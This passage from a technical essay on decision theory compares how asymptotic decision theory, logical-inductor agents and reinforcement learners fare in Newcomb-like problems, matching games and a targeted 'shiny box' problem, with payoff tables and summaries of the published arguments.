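U_t = 1,000 · Ind(A_t = 2)  +  1,000,000 · P_t(A_t = 1)
```

"Ind" is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Dividing by 1,001,000 would bring the payoffs into the required range, but dollars are easier to follow. Garrabrant used the same structure in his argument against exploration. He changed the five-and-ten problem so that the agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one for being predicted to take the five.

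LIDT compares the expected payoff given each action. P_t(A_t = 1) is a number the agent can look up before it acts, and it is the same whichever action the agent then takes. The comparison therefore always favours action 2 by 1,000 dollars:

| Inductor's probability of action 1 | Payoff for action 1 | Payoff for action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

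Suppose the agent starts in the top row, usually taking action 1 and exploring action 2 on one round in a hundred. The inductor can't predict which rounds those will be, so the opaque box holds the same amount on exploring rounds as on the others. Each time the agent explores action 2, it earns 1,000 dollars more than usual, so it learns to take action 2 regularly. The inductor learns to expect this, the price of action 1 falls, and the agent moves down the table. In the bottom row, exploring action 1 earns 1,000 dollars less than usual, so the agent has no reason to go back.

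If the agent explores in one round out of a hundred, the price of action 1 stays near 0.01, which is still worth about 10,000 dollars a round. As exploration becomes rarer, this amount shrinks to zero, and the agent is left with the 1,000 dollars.

A stronger predictor would prevent the slide. If it could foresee the exploring rounds, an agent that explored action 2 would find the opaque box empty, and one that explored action 1 would find a million dollars in it. LIDT would then learn to take action 1. It fails here because the predictor knows no more than the agent's own inductor does. (For the same reason, Garrabrant notes, LIDT defects in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.)

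### The same failure in reinforcement learning

This failure doesn't depend on logical inductors. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate the reward for each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In the environments they studied, rewards depend both on the action taken and directly on the learner's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action.

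In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, if the learner one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. Taking both boxes adds 5 in either case. The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10 a round.

Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can't settle on that policy. Their theorem assumes that, in the limit, the learner takes only actions with the highest estimated value, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy. If the policy does converge, every action it still takes must be optimal given the policy itself, because otherwise the learner would eventually discover a better action by exploring and move away. The paper calls such a policy strongly ratifiable, after a doctrine in philosophical decision theory.

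Always one-boxing fails this test, because a learner known to one-box would get 15 by taking both boxes. Any mixture also fails, because one-boxing always earns 5 less than two-boxing under the same policy. Only constant two-boxing passes, and it earns 5 a round, half of what the best policy earns.

The predictor here responds to the learner's probabilities, which a rare exploratory choice barely changes. The same is true of LIDT's predictor. In both cases the learner tries an action in a way that barely affects the prediction, gets an accurate result, and draws the wrong conclusion about what would happen if it took that action regularly.

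Bell and colleagues give an example with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. They treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving may well do better in the experiment. Once many careful cars are on the road and drivers know that they are timid, they cut in front of them more often, a disadvantage that the daily experiment would never have revealed.

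The theorem need not apply to a learner that stops exploring. Bell and colleagues show that such a learner only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it continues to take are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including constant one-boxing. But a learner like this keeps one-boxing only because it has stopped trying two-boxing, and it could get stuck on a bad action in the same way. They also cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies rather than single actions. These learners converge on the policy with the highest expected payoff among those they consider, which here is one-boxing. SADT also compares whole strategies, but it gets their values from an embedder instead of from trials.

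### How ADT gets the million

For SADT, the payoff has to become a function of an agent. The natural way to write it puts the input in both places where the agent's action appears:

```
E_t(a) = 1,000 · Ind(a_t = 2)  +  1,000,000 · P_t(a_t = 1)
```

Suppose the list contains "always take action 1" and "always take action 2". A program that always outputs 1 is easy to predict, so the inductor's probability that it outputs 1 approaches 100%, and the first strategy earns about 1,000,000 dollars. For the second strategy, that probability approaches zero, so it earns only about 1,000 dollars. The argmax agent therefore copies the first strategy.

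LIDT never makes this comparison. It estimates the payoff of action 2 at the current price of action 1, while the embedder assigns a new price for each strategy.

The predictor has to predict the real agent, which is more complicated than "always take action 1". As the argmax agent keeps copying the first strategy, the inductor learns to expect this, and the real opaque box fills up. In the limit, the agent earns what the embedder gives for the strategy it copies.

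In a 2018 rewrite of ADT, Diffractor tentatively extends this success to two other predictor problems, with about 90% confidence. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. In XOR blackmail, an honest and accurate predictor sends a demand for money only if either a disaster has happened or the recipient will pay, but not both.

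Soares and Fallenstein describe a case with the structure of XOR blackmail. An AI system that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the system perfectly, may send it a message asking for 100 million. Once the message arrives, paying implies there is no scandal, and refusing implies there is one. A system that judges actions by what they are evidence for therefore pays, because it prefers losing 100 million to losing 150 million.

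Comparing the two strategies from the start gives a different result. A system that always pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal. It loses 100 million in 99.6% of cases and 150 million in the rest, or 100.2 million on average. A system that always refuses loses only the cost of the scandal, which averages 0.6 million. An embedder that runs the prediction on the strategy it receives would give these two averages, so SADT would refuse. With such an embedder in the hitchhiker problem, a traveller who never pays would be left in the desert, so SADT would pay.

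Diffractor did not extend the claim to counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a coin. On one outcome it asks for a small payment, and on the other it gives a large prize to anyone who would have paid. ADT already knows how the coin landed when it compares strategies, so it refuses to pay. It could instead choose a strategy using little computing power, before it has worked out how the coin landed, and then use all its power to carry out that strategy. But there is no standard way to decide how much less power to use for the first step.

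### A second embedder that fits the same payoffs

The 2018 argument that ADT takes action 1 assumes that ADT learns to use the embedder E. Another embedder keeps the prediction about the real agent and changes only the action:

```
F_t(a) = 1,000 · Ind(a_t = 2)  +  1,000,000 · P_t(ADT_t = 1)
```

F repeats LIDT's mistake. It also passes the reality filter, because E and F are the same formula when the input is ADT itself, so no observed payoff can distinguish them.

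ADT picks the more optimistic of E and F. The best payoff in E is 1,000,000, from action 1. The best payoff in F, from action 2, is 1,000 plus 1,000,000 times the probability that ADT takes action 1. If the agent reliably took action 1, that probability would be close to 1 and F's best payoff would be about 1,001,000, so the agent would switch to F and take both boxes. If it reliably took both boxes, F's best payoff would drop to about 1,000 and the agent would switch back to E.

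Demski described a similar cycle in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). He worried that a related learning agent facing a slow predictor might settle on two-boxing, or might never settle. After a period of one-boxing, a model in which two-boxing pays more looks attractive, and after a period of two-boxing, a model in which one-boxing pays more does.

By a rough calculation, the cycle would cost ADT an average of about 999 dollars per round. The two offers are equal when the probability of action 1 is 0.999. If the inductor's probability stayed above that, the agent would predictably take action 2, and if it stayed below, the agent would predictably take action 1. Neither can last, so the probability should hover around 0.999. The agent would then take both boxes on about one round in a thousand and average 999,001 dollars, instead of the 1,000,000 it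 could have had.

The loss is small only because the transparent box holds so little money. If it held 500,000 dollars, the offers would be equal at a probability of one half, and the agent would average 750,000 dollars instead of a million. ADT still does much better than LIDT in the original problem, but it takes action 1 on every round only if F is missing from its list or something other than observed payoffs rules F out.

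### Writing numbers that sum to ten

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor gains nothing from being right. In a two-player version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the weaker side has money at stake too. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. (They credit the game to Slepnev, though Wei Dai believes he was the first to propose it.)

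One player is a human. The other is a program that can simulate the human completely and uses updateless decision theory (UDT), which tries to choose the best overall policy instead of reacting to each observation. The human doesn't know how UDT works in detail, but has heard that it is a powerful predictor. The human reasons that if they write 9, the program will foresee it and write 1, because one dollar is better than nothing. So the human writes 9. The program foresees this and writes 1, so the human gets nine dollars and the program gets one.

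Nine is the highest number the human can write that still lets the program get something. Writing 10 would be riskier for the human, because the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

Because the program can simulate the human, it is in the same position as the agent in Drescher's problem. It treats the human's number as fixed and makes the best reply to it. The human can't simulate the program but can predict that it will reply this way, and so can take most of the money by writing 9. The result would be the same if the human wrote 9 and showed it to the program before the program chose its number.

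The human's forecast doesn't even have to be very reliable. Gram_Stone, in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reduces the game to numbers from 0 to 3 that must add up to 3 or less. The interesting choices are 1 and 2:

| | Other writes 1 | Other writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Write 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Write 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the opponent predicts the first player correctly with probability p and makes the best reply to its prediction. Writing 1 earns the first player 1 dollar whatever happens. Writing 2 earns 2 dollars if the opponent predicts it and nothing otherwise, an average of 2p dollars, so it is better when p is greater than 1/2. As commenters pointed out, this isn't a prisoner's dilemma despite the title, because the best reply to an opponent who writes 2 is to write 1, which makes the game closer to chicken.

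The stronger player would do better if it refused to accept less than 5 and the human could foresee this. Proof-based versions of UDT don't follow this policy, because once they prove that the human writes 9, writing 1 gives the highest payoff they can prove.

### Is the problem fair?

These results count against an agent only if the problem is fair, which roughly means that it rewards agents for what they do and not for how they decide. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor's choice depends only on which boxes the agent will take. Agent simulates predictor is harder to classify. Two agents might both take one box, one after a short argument the predictor can follow and the other after a computation too long for it. The predictor could then fill the box only for the first agent, although both act alike.

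Slepnev has defined several formal classes of fair problems for UDT, and agent simulates predictor does not translate into any of them. He thinks it isn't fair in spirit, though he regards the question as open. Wei Dai rejects this use of "fair". He considers a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he sees this problem as a simplified form of bargaining between parties of unequal power. He also sees no reason to think it is unsolvable. If one decision theory did well on problems like this and another did well on the rest, an agent could work out which kind it was facing and then use the appropriate theory.

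Jessica Taylor argues that the problem is fair in its asymptotic form, where it repeats over a long sequence of instances and the predictor is a logical inductor that has seen all the earlier ones. If the agent acts on a consistent policy, the inductor will learn that policy whatever the agent's source code looks like, so the payoff depends only on the policy.

This is a good reason to study the sequence instead of the single case, as long as the inductor can learn the policy. It doesn't apply to Drescher's original problem, where the predictor makes one forecast by reasoning about the agent's design.

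### Repeated play with a slow predictor

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, doubts that the purely logical version is fair. In her exchange with Demski under Finnveden's post, she argued that one can't separate how an agent should decide from how it learned about its situation. She said that any reinforcement learner that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly will end up one-boxing, because one-boxing is followed by money.

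Kosoy's claim is compatible with Bell and colleagues' negative result because the two concern different predictors. Kosoy's claim holds if the box is full whenever the learner actually takes one box, including on exploratory rounds. Bell and colleagues agree that an ordinary learning model covers a predictor that forecasts the actual action with fixed accuracy. Their negative result concerns a predictor that has access only to the learner's action probabilities.

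Demski asked what would happen with a predictor that is much slower than the agent but learns. Kosoy answered that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can work out that one-boxing for long enough will make the predictor fill the box, so the agent will one-box. She added that if the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the agent will two-box. She didn't think two-boxing in that case was necessarily a failure. She had once joked that a "predictor" could be the single line of code `return DEFECT` with the comment "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." Nobody would blame an agent for failing to make that program cooperate, and she saw no clear line between it and a very weak predictor.

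Kosoy's first case relies on the agent caring about later rounds, but an agent using ADT does not care about them. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round's payoff. This is worth it unless the agent values a dollar next round at less than a tenth of a cent today.

Demski pressed on this exception. If the agent discounts the future steeply enough, or expects this to be the last such problem it meets, future rounds give it no reason to one-box. Kosoy replied that the agent should then take both boxes, because it prefers the money now. Demski objected that if both sides have time to think before the first round, the predictor could learn from smaller problems of the same kind and predict correctly in the first round. An agent that one-boxes would then earn more in that round, however little it cared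 about the future.

Kosoy objected that an agent with far more computing power could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so we can't assume the predictor will be right. Demski agreed that the agent could do this but saw no reason why it would want to. He suggested that the agent could decide early, since a slow predictor can follow the first steps of the agent's deliberation even if it can't follow the rest. If the agent settles on one-boxing near the start, the predictor can see that it has. The agent could learn to do this by practising on smaller problems, where it would notice that deciding early sometimes leads to better results.

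Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and sketched a way to build it. She treated one-boxing as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate what the agent will do. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs no program that requires too much computation for the predictor. If the simulation fails, the predictor might, for example, defect by default. The agent can then learn from experience that the predictor cooperates if the agent avoids those programs and cooperates. If the agent can't exploit the predictor, mutual cooperation is the best it can get, so it learns to cooperate and avoid those programs.

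## Matching another player's choice

Players in the matching game want only to make the same choice, so neither can gain by outwitting the other. The game is a counterexample to the main theorem of the 2016 version of asymptotic decision theory, even though it looks easier than Newcomb's problem. The theorem fails because an agent that hesitates between two equally good options can do worse than if it had picked one.

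Agents in the 2016 version may randomise, so let p be the probability that the agent plays A. In the copy embedder, the opponent also plays A with probability p, and each player draws independently. They both play A with probability p² and both play B with probability (1 − p)². Since a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays nothing, the embedder is:

```
E_t(p) = p² + (1 − p)²
```

An agent that always plays A or always plays B earns 1. An agent that plays A with probability 0.9 earns 0.82, and one that plays A and B with equal probability earns 0.5, the lowest value the formula can take.

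### Why the 2016 theorem fails

Under the theorem's conditions, SADT with the correct embedder does at least as well in the limit as every strategy on its list. The matching game meets these conditions because the payoff changes smoothly with p and the two constant strategies never change.

Suppose the list contains "always play A" and "always play B". The inductor's expectations for both approach 1, so SADT's softened argmax eventually weights them equally. SADT and its copy then each play A half the time, and SADT earns 0.5 while both strategies on its list earn 1.

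Making the argmax less soft doesn't help, because the two strategies are exactly tied and SADT mixes them evenly at every softness setting. If their payoffs were 1 and 0.95, a low enough setting would make SADT choose the better one. In the theorem, the number of rounds goes to infinity at a fixed setting before the setting is lowered, so the limit is also an even mixture. The loss grows with the number of options. If the players had to match on one of ten actions, SADT would get only 0.1.

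*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, Diffractor's 2018 rewrite of the theory, used this game as a counterexample. The original proof groups strategies by limiting payoff and correctly shows that SADT ends up using only strategies from the best class. The next step is that, for any strategy in that class, the distance between SADT's output and the strategy's output goes to zero "by the definition of soft_argmax". This doesn't follow, because strategies in the same class need only have the same limiting payoff. "Always play A" and "always play B" are in the same class but never do the same thing, so a mixture of them stays far from both.

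The first commenter on the post took the error as a sign that people had not been checking decision theory arguments rigorously enough. Another commenter suggested that the proof might be valid, because Diffractor's other counterexample required an opponent that the original theory could not express. When Diffractor pointed to this step, the commenter conceded the error but added that some similar result might still hold.

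The faulty step is easy to miss because mixing tied strategies is often harmless. Against an opponent who plays A with a fixed probability q, a player who plays A with probability p earns pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is linear in p. The two pure strategies tie only when q is one half, and then every mixture also earns one half. The payoff in agent simulates predictor is linear too. If the predictor's confidence in action 1 equals the agent's true probability p of taking it, the payoff is 1,000(1 − p) + 1,000,000p, so this result, the theory's best-known success, doesn't depend on the faulty step. But in the copy embedder, p describes both players, so the payoff contains p².

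The loss also depends on the players drawing independently. If both use the same coin toss, they always match and earn 1. The 2018 agent always picks a definite action. It may switch between A and B from round to round as the two estimates cross, but in the copy embedder the opponent switches with it, so the payoff stays at 1. If tossing a separate coin were added to the list of actions, SADT would not choose it, because its estimated payoff is only 0.5.

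### When one match is better than the other

Now suppose that matching on A still pays 1 but matching on B pays only 0.5. The copy embedder becomes:

```
E_t(p) = p² + 0.5 · (1 − p)²
```

"Always play A" earns 1 and "always play B" earns 0.5. There is no tie, so both versions of SADT choose A.

By contrast, an agent that treats its opponent's habit as given expects to earn q from playing A and 0.5(1 − q) from playing B, where q is the probability that the opponent plays A. A is better only when q is above one third. If both players are used to playing B, each has a good reason to continue, even though both would earn twice as much if they both switched to A.

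Exploration may not move the agents from B to A. Two LIDT agents with different logical inductors might each usually play B and explore A on one round in a hundred. If they explore on unrelated rounds, they both explore A on the same round only about once in 10,000 rounds. When one agent tries A, the other also plays A only one time in a hundred, so A earns about 0.01 on average and B about 0.495. Each agent correctly learns that A does badly against an opponent that usually plays B.

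If the opponent is an exact copy with the same inductor, both explore on the same rounds, so whenever one tries A, the other does too and both receive 1. LIDT then learns that A yields a higher payoff and switches to it. So LIDT's choice can depend on whether the two players explore on the same rounds, even when the payoff table and the players' usual actions are the same.

ADT as a whole must also choose an embedder. The main alternative to the copy embedder here is the delusion embedder, which changes the agent's own action but leaves the opponent, an identical agent, unchanged. This embedder's payoffs depend on what the opponent usually does.

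| Embedder | Play A | Play B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Delusion, when the agent usually plays B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Delusion, when the agent usually plays A | 1 | 0 |

Both embedders return the true payoff when given the agent itself, so both pass the reality filter. If the agent usually plays B, the copy embedder has the higher best payoff, and ADT switches to A. Once the agent usually plays A, both embedders assign their best payoff, 1, to A, so ADT stays with A. In the agent simulates predictor problem, by contrast, the corresponding pair of embedders could make ADT alternate between one-boxing and two-boxing. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* raises doubts about choosing embedders optimistically, but in this game doing so leads to the best outcome.

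The copy embedder is wrong if the opponent is a simple program that always plays B. Suppose ADT's list also contains the correct embedder, which assigns payoffs of 0 to A and 0.5 to B. Let x be the inductor's probability that ADT plays A. When applied to the agent itself, the copy embedder returns x + 0.5(1 − x) on average, while the real payoff averages 0.5(1 − x). The gap is x, so the copy embedder passes the filter only while x is below the tolerance δ_t. If ADT became likely to play A, the copy embedder would fail and ADT would return to B, but once ADT was almost certain to play B, the copy embedder would pass again and give ADT a reason to play A. By this rough calculation, x stays below the tolerance and shrinks to zero with it. ADT still plays A occasionally, but ever more rarely, and its average payoff approaches 0.5, the most it can get against this opponent.

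### More than one stable outcome

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only its own. The unequal matching game has three: both players always play A, both always play B, or each plays A with probability one third. In the third, playing A and playing B both earn an average of one third against the other player's mixture, so neither player gains by changing.

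The even mixture that makes SADT fail in the equal-payoff game is also a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 version would therefore pass a test of only whether an agent reaches an equilibrium. The matching game also tests equilibrium selection, meaning which equilibrium an agent reaches when there are several.

There is no general theory of learning to rely on here. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017) reports a proof that no way of adapting to earlier rounds leads efficiently to even an approximate Nash equilibrium in every game. But matching is an easy game, and many simple learners reach an equilibrium in it, though their starting point can determine which one.

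The replicator dynamic, a standard model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common, shows this dependence. The players move towards A if both start out playing it more than a third of the time, and towards B if both start below a third. In *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) call the limiting behaviour of learners one of game theory's most fundamental open questions. They use a map of the game's outcomes, with an arrow wherever one player would gain by changing its own move. They disproved the conjecture that each place where the dynamic can settle corresponds to exactly one group of outcomes that no arrow leaves. In the matching game, the two groups are "both play A" and "both play B", and the map doesn't indicate which one the players will reach.

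### Logical inductors and correlated equilibria

For logical inductors, the main result concerns correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play in which no player gains by departing from its assigned move. Suppose an umpire tosses a coin in the unequal matching game and tells both players to play A on heads and B on tails. A player told to play B knows the other was told the same, so it gets 0.5 by obeying and nothing by switching. The players average 0.75, an average that none of the three Nash equilibria gives. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so allowing correlated equilibria only adds possible outcomes.

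Players don't need a real umpire. In *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, Diffractor considers LIDT players that explore ever more rarely. The proof groups the rounds in which a player's inductor gave nearly the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. The groups overlap a little because traders can't make bets that depend on a sharp cutoff in the probabilities. Within a group, each outcome occurs about as often as its probability implies. Except when exploring, the player almost never takes an action that is clearly worse than another according to those probabilities.

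The rounds in which the player chose A fall into several groups, and in each group A was a best reply to the opponent's average play. An action that is a best reply to each of several averages is also a best reply to any weighted average of them, so the player would not have gained by switching to B in every round in which it chose A. The same holds for its other actions and for the other players, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium. Any long-run pattern to which their play keeps returning is therefore a correlated equilibrium, though the players need not settle on a single one.

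This guarantees little in the unequal matching game. The correlated equilibria include every alternation between matching on A and matching on B, and their average payoffs range from one third to 1. The theorem rules out players who mismatch forever, but it allows them to stay at B, or to play A on odd-numbered rounds and B on even ones. Diffractor sketches how inductors might pick up this kind of pattern from rich traders who bet one way on odd rounds and the other way on even ones. Once both players follow the pattern, they mismatch if either explores the other action, so the pattern can survive after the traders have gone broke. Diffractor considered this plausible but did not prove it.

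The theorem also assumes that, in the limit, a player can infer nothing about its opponent's move from its own. Diffractor thought this reasonable for players that are all bad enough at predicting one another. A commenter asked for a proof that it holds in any non-trivial case, such as when the players are perfectly symmetric. The assumption fails in the matching game when a player faces an exact copy of itself, because a player that plays A can be certain that its copy does too. LIDT escapes from B in this case, so the theorem doesn't cover the players for whom learning works best in this game.

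### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues define a rational learner differently. In each round, their agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward of its choice and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given, so it needs no embedder. Instead, the agent considers hypotheses, each of which specifies an option for every round and the reward to expect from it.

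A "boundedly rational inductive agent", or BRIA, meets two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only if the agent tests it infinitely often by doing what it recommends, and the total of promised minus actual rewards on those tests grows without limit.

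One way to build a BRIA is to hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, so even one that has gone broke can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The resulting agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

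Against an exact copy in the unequal matching game, a BRIA learns to play A. The hypothesis "play A and receive 1" is correct on every test, because the copy plays A too. The agent has no good reason to keep rejecting it, so the agent's estimate must rise to 1, and its average reward must follow. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can easily identify an option that yields at least some computable reward whenever the agent takes it, its average reward will be at least that amount in the limit.

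Playing A guarantees nothing against a separate BRIA, which might play B. For this case, Oesterheld and colleagues prove what they call a folk theorem. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. For any joint pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two BRIAs whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, any two BRIAs that consider at least the simplest hypotheses each average no less than their maximin payoff.

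In the matching game, either action earns nothing if the opponent plays the other, so the maximin payoff is zero and almost any pattern is possible. Two BRIAs can always play A, always play B, or mismatch on nine rounds out of ten and match on A on the tenth, for an average payoff of 0.1. The last pattern isn't even a correlated equilibrium, because a player who sees itself playing B would know that the other is playing A and would gain by switching.

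The proof makes each agent's tests coincide with unfavourable moves by the other. Suppose the pattern is "always play B". On most rounds both agents play B, and each states an estimate of 0.4, a little below what it earns. On a small, random fraction of rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than 0.4, while the other plays whatever is worst for the action being tested. For example, "Play A and receive 0.9" is tested when the opponent is playing B, so it earns nothing each time, and the agent has good grounds for rejecting it. Each agent tries only to maximise its reward in the current round, so these unfavourable moves are not deliberate punishment.

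The theorem shows that such pairs exist, not that two BRIAs built separately are likely to behave this way. Oesterheld and colleagues value the range of outcomes it allows, because their agents can cooperate in games where standard learners don't. In matching, however, this range means that the rationality conditions alone do not lead separate agents to the better outcome. The paper leaves open whether the frequencies of a BRIA's actions converge to Nash or correlated equilibria. The folk theorem already provides pairs for which they don't, so convergence would require further conditions, such as limits on how the two agents' tests can coincide.

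## A game that punishes one decision procedure

Diffractor gave two counterexamples to the 2016 theorem. The 2018 argmax agent does well in one, the matching game, but fails in the other. In that second game, a predictor predicts which action one particular decision procedure would take and rewards only the opposite action. The game meets asymptotic decision theory's original definition of fairness, although it may seem an unfair test because it targets one procedure.

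### Why "best" needs a class of fair problems

No decision theory does best on every problem. A reader of drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) illustrated this with "alphabetic decision theory", whose users write a description of each option and pick the one that comes first alphabetically. It is a terrible method, but its users do best if somebody pays them 1,000 dollars and tortures everyone else. Anyone who claims that a theory is best therefore needs a rule for excluding such problems.

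Decision theories can also be judged on their reasoning instead of their winnings, for instance by whether they ever take a dominated action, one that some other action beats or equals in every case. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that this test isn't neutral, because every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates if the prediction stays fixed when the action changes, but one-boxing comes out ahead if the prediction changes with the action. The paper favors comparing theories by how much they tend to earn in practice, which still requires choosing which problems to use.

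Under the first definition, a problem is fair if any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. The 2018 embedders meet this definition because they take only actions as input. The definition excludes the alphabetic example and a case that drnickbone calls "Discrimination", in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for any agent that runs one particular decision theory.

### Fair problems with a target

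The theory drnickbone had in mind was timeless decision theory (TDT). A TDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of every accurate copy of its own reasoning, and it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. TDT's main rival is causal decision theory (CDT). A CDT agent judges an action only by what it causes, and it takes both boxes.

In drnickbone's first problem, the predictor, called Omega, announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. One box holds 1,000 dollars. The other holds 1,000,000 dollars if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if it took both. A real TDT agent reasons that it and the simulation will choose alike, so it takes only the second box and gets 1,000,000 dollars. Agents that don't use TDT can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so they take both and get 1,001,000 dollars. Omega could raise the amount in the first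 box to as much as 1,000,000 dollars, and the other agents would then get up to twice as much as the TDT agent.

The second problem has ten boxes, and the agent may take only one. Omega works out how likely a TDT agent is to take each box and puts a million dollars in the least likely one, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. The TDT agent's best strategy is to take each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of winning, and adding more boxes lowers that chance. Because this strategy creates a tie, the million is in box 1, where any other agent can take it.

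Both problems are fair by the definition, since the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes. Readers of the post disagreed about whether they are fair in a deeper sense. Some pointed out that every agent except TDT knows it isn't the simulation, so TDT has less information than its rivals. Another suggested that a program identical to TDT except for some trivial detail could notice that it differs from the simulated program, take both boxes and win. But each such variant has its own version of the problem, in which Omega simulates that variant. Programs that treat trivial differences as important might also stop cooperating with each other in the prisoner's dilemma.

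A later variant from the same discussion treats both theories alike. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the second box if the simulated agent takes one box. A real TDT agent takes one box and averages 500,000 dollars, while a real CDT agent takes both and averages 501,000. (The comment gives 500,500, but taking both boxes always adds the full 1,000.) The TDT agent can't match the CDT agent's average by taking both boxes too, because Omega would then never fill the second box and each agent would get only 1,000.

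*Third-person counterfactuals* points out that an optimality theorem for UDT is about whether another agent would have done better, not whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. In the coin variant, TDT does badly by the first standard and well by the second.

The same trick works against many decision theories besides TDT, and provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove, makes this exact. For each decision theory in a broad class, one can write a fair problem that runs the theory on that same problem, gives the second-best outcome to any agent that takes the theory's action, and gives the best outcome to any agent that doesn't. So no theory in the class is optimal on every fair problem. Yet each fair problem assigns one outcome to each action, so for each problem some constant action is best. A version of UDT will find that action if its axioms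 include enough true facts about what each action leads to. The targeted theory cannot derive those facts about a problem that contains the theory itself.

### The shiny box

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* turns the idea into a problem in which the agent may take one of two boxes. Omega predicts which box a particular decision procedure would take, leaves that box empty and puts $1,000 in the other. One of the boxes is also shiny, and the agent values the shininess at $10.

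In a single round, an agent using the targeted procedure knows that whichever box it takes will be empty, so it takes the shiny one and gets $10. Agents using other procedures can follow the same reasoning, take the blank box and get $1,000.

To aim the problem at the argmax agent, let Omega run that agent's program. The embedder, in dollars, is:

```
E_t(shiny) = 10 + 1,000 · Ind( am_t(E) = blank )
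E_t(blank) =      1,000 · Ind( am_t(E) = shiny )
```

The embedder and the agent refer to each other, which programs can do by the same standard construction that lets ADT refer to itself. Suppose the agent's list contains "always take the shiny box" and "always take the blank box", and let p be the inductor's probability that the agent takes the shiny box. The expected payoffs of the two strategies are 10 + 1,000(1 − p) and 1,000p, respectively. They are equal when p = 1,010/2,000, or 50.5%.

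If p stayed above 50.5%, the blank box would look better and the agent would predictably take it, so the inductor would have to lower p. If p stayed below 50.5%, the agent would predictably take the shiny box, and the inductor would have to raise p. So p approaches 50.5%, and the agent's choice looks to its own inductor like the toss of a slightly weighted coin. Omega can still predict the choice because it runs the program and sees the result.

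| Strategy | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Always take the shiny box | 505 |
| Always take the blank box | 505 |
| Argmax agent | 5.05 |
| Run the argmax agent, then take the other box | 1,004.95 |

The argmax agent always finds its box empty, so its only earnings are the 10 dollars it gets for the shiny box on 50.5% of rounds. Both strategies on its list beat it by about 500 dollars a round, so it dominates neither.

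Diffractor gives slightly different figures of 50.25% for the shiny box, 502.5 dollars for each constant strategy and 5.025 dollars for the agent. These don't follow from the stated payoffs, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The first two would be right if the shiny box were worth 5 dollars, but then the agent would earn about 2.51 dollars.

The agent's beliefs here are true, unlike in five-and-ten, where a rich trader kept the agent away from the better action by enforcing a false belief. After each round, anyone can check that the other box held the money. The estimate of 505 dollars is accurate, so no trader can profit by correcting it. The inductor can also learn that the agent averages about 5 dollars, but the argmax formula doesn't use that number because it compares only the strategies on the list. Diffractor notes that any decision theory that treats the environment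 as a function and plugs actions into it has this weakness.

LIDT would behave differently in a version aimed at it. It uses payoffs conditional on its own actions. If Omega also foresees its exploration, those payoffs are 10 dollars for the shiny box and nothing for the blank one, so LIDT takes the shiny box on nearly every round. It averages almost 10 dollars, about twice what the argmax agent gets in the version aimed at that agent. But an agent that always takes the blank box would earn nearly 1,000 dollars in LIDT's version, so LIDT fails the comparison with other agents by an even wider margin.

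### Why the 2016 theorem escapes

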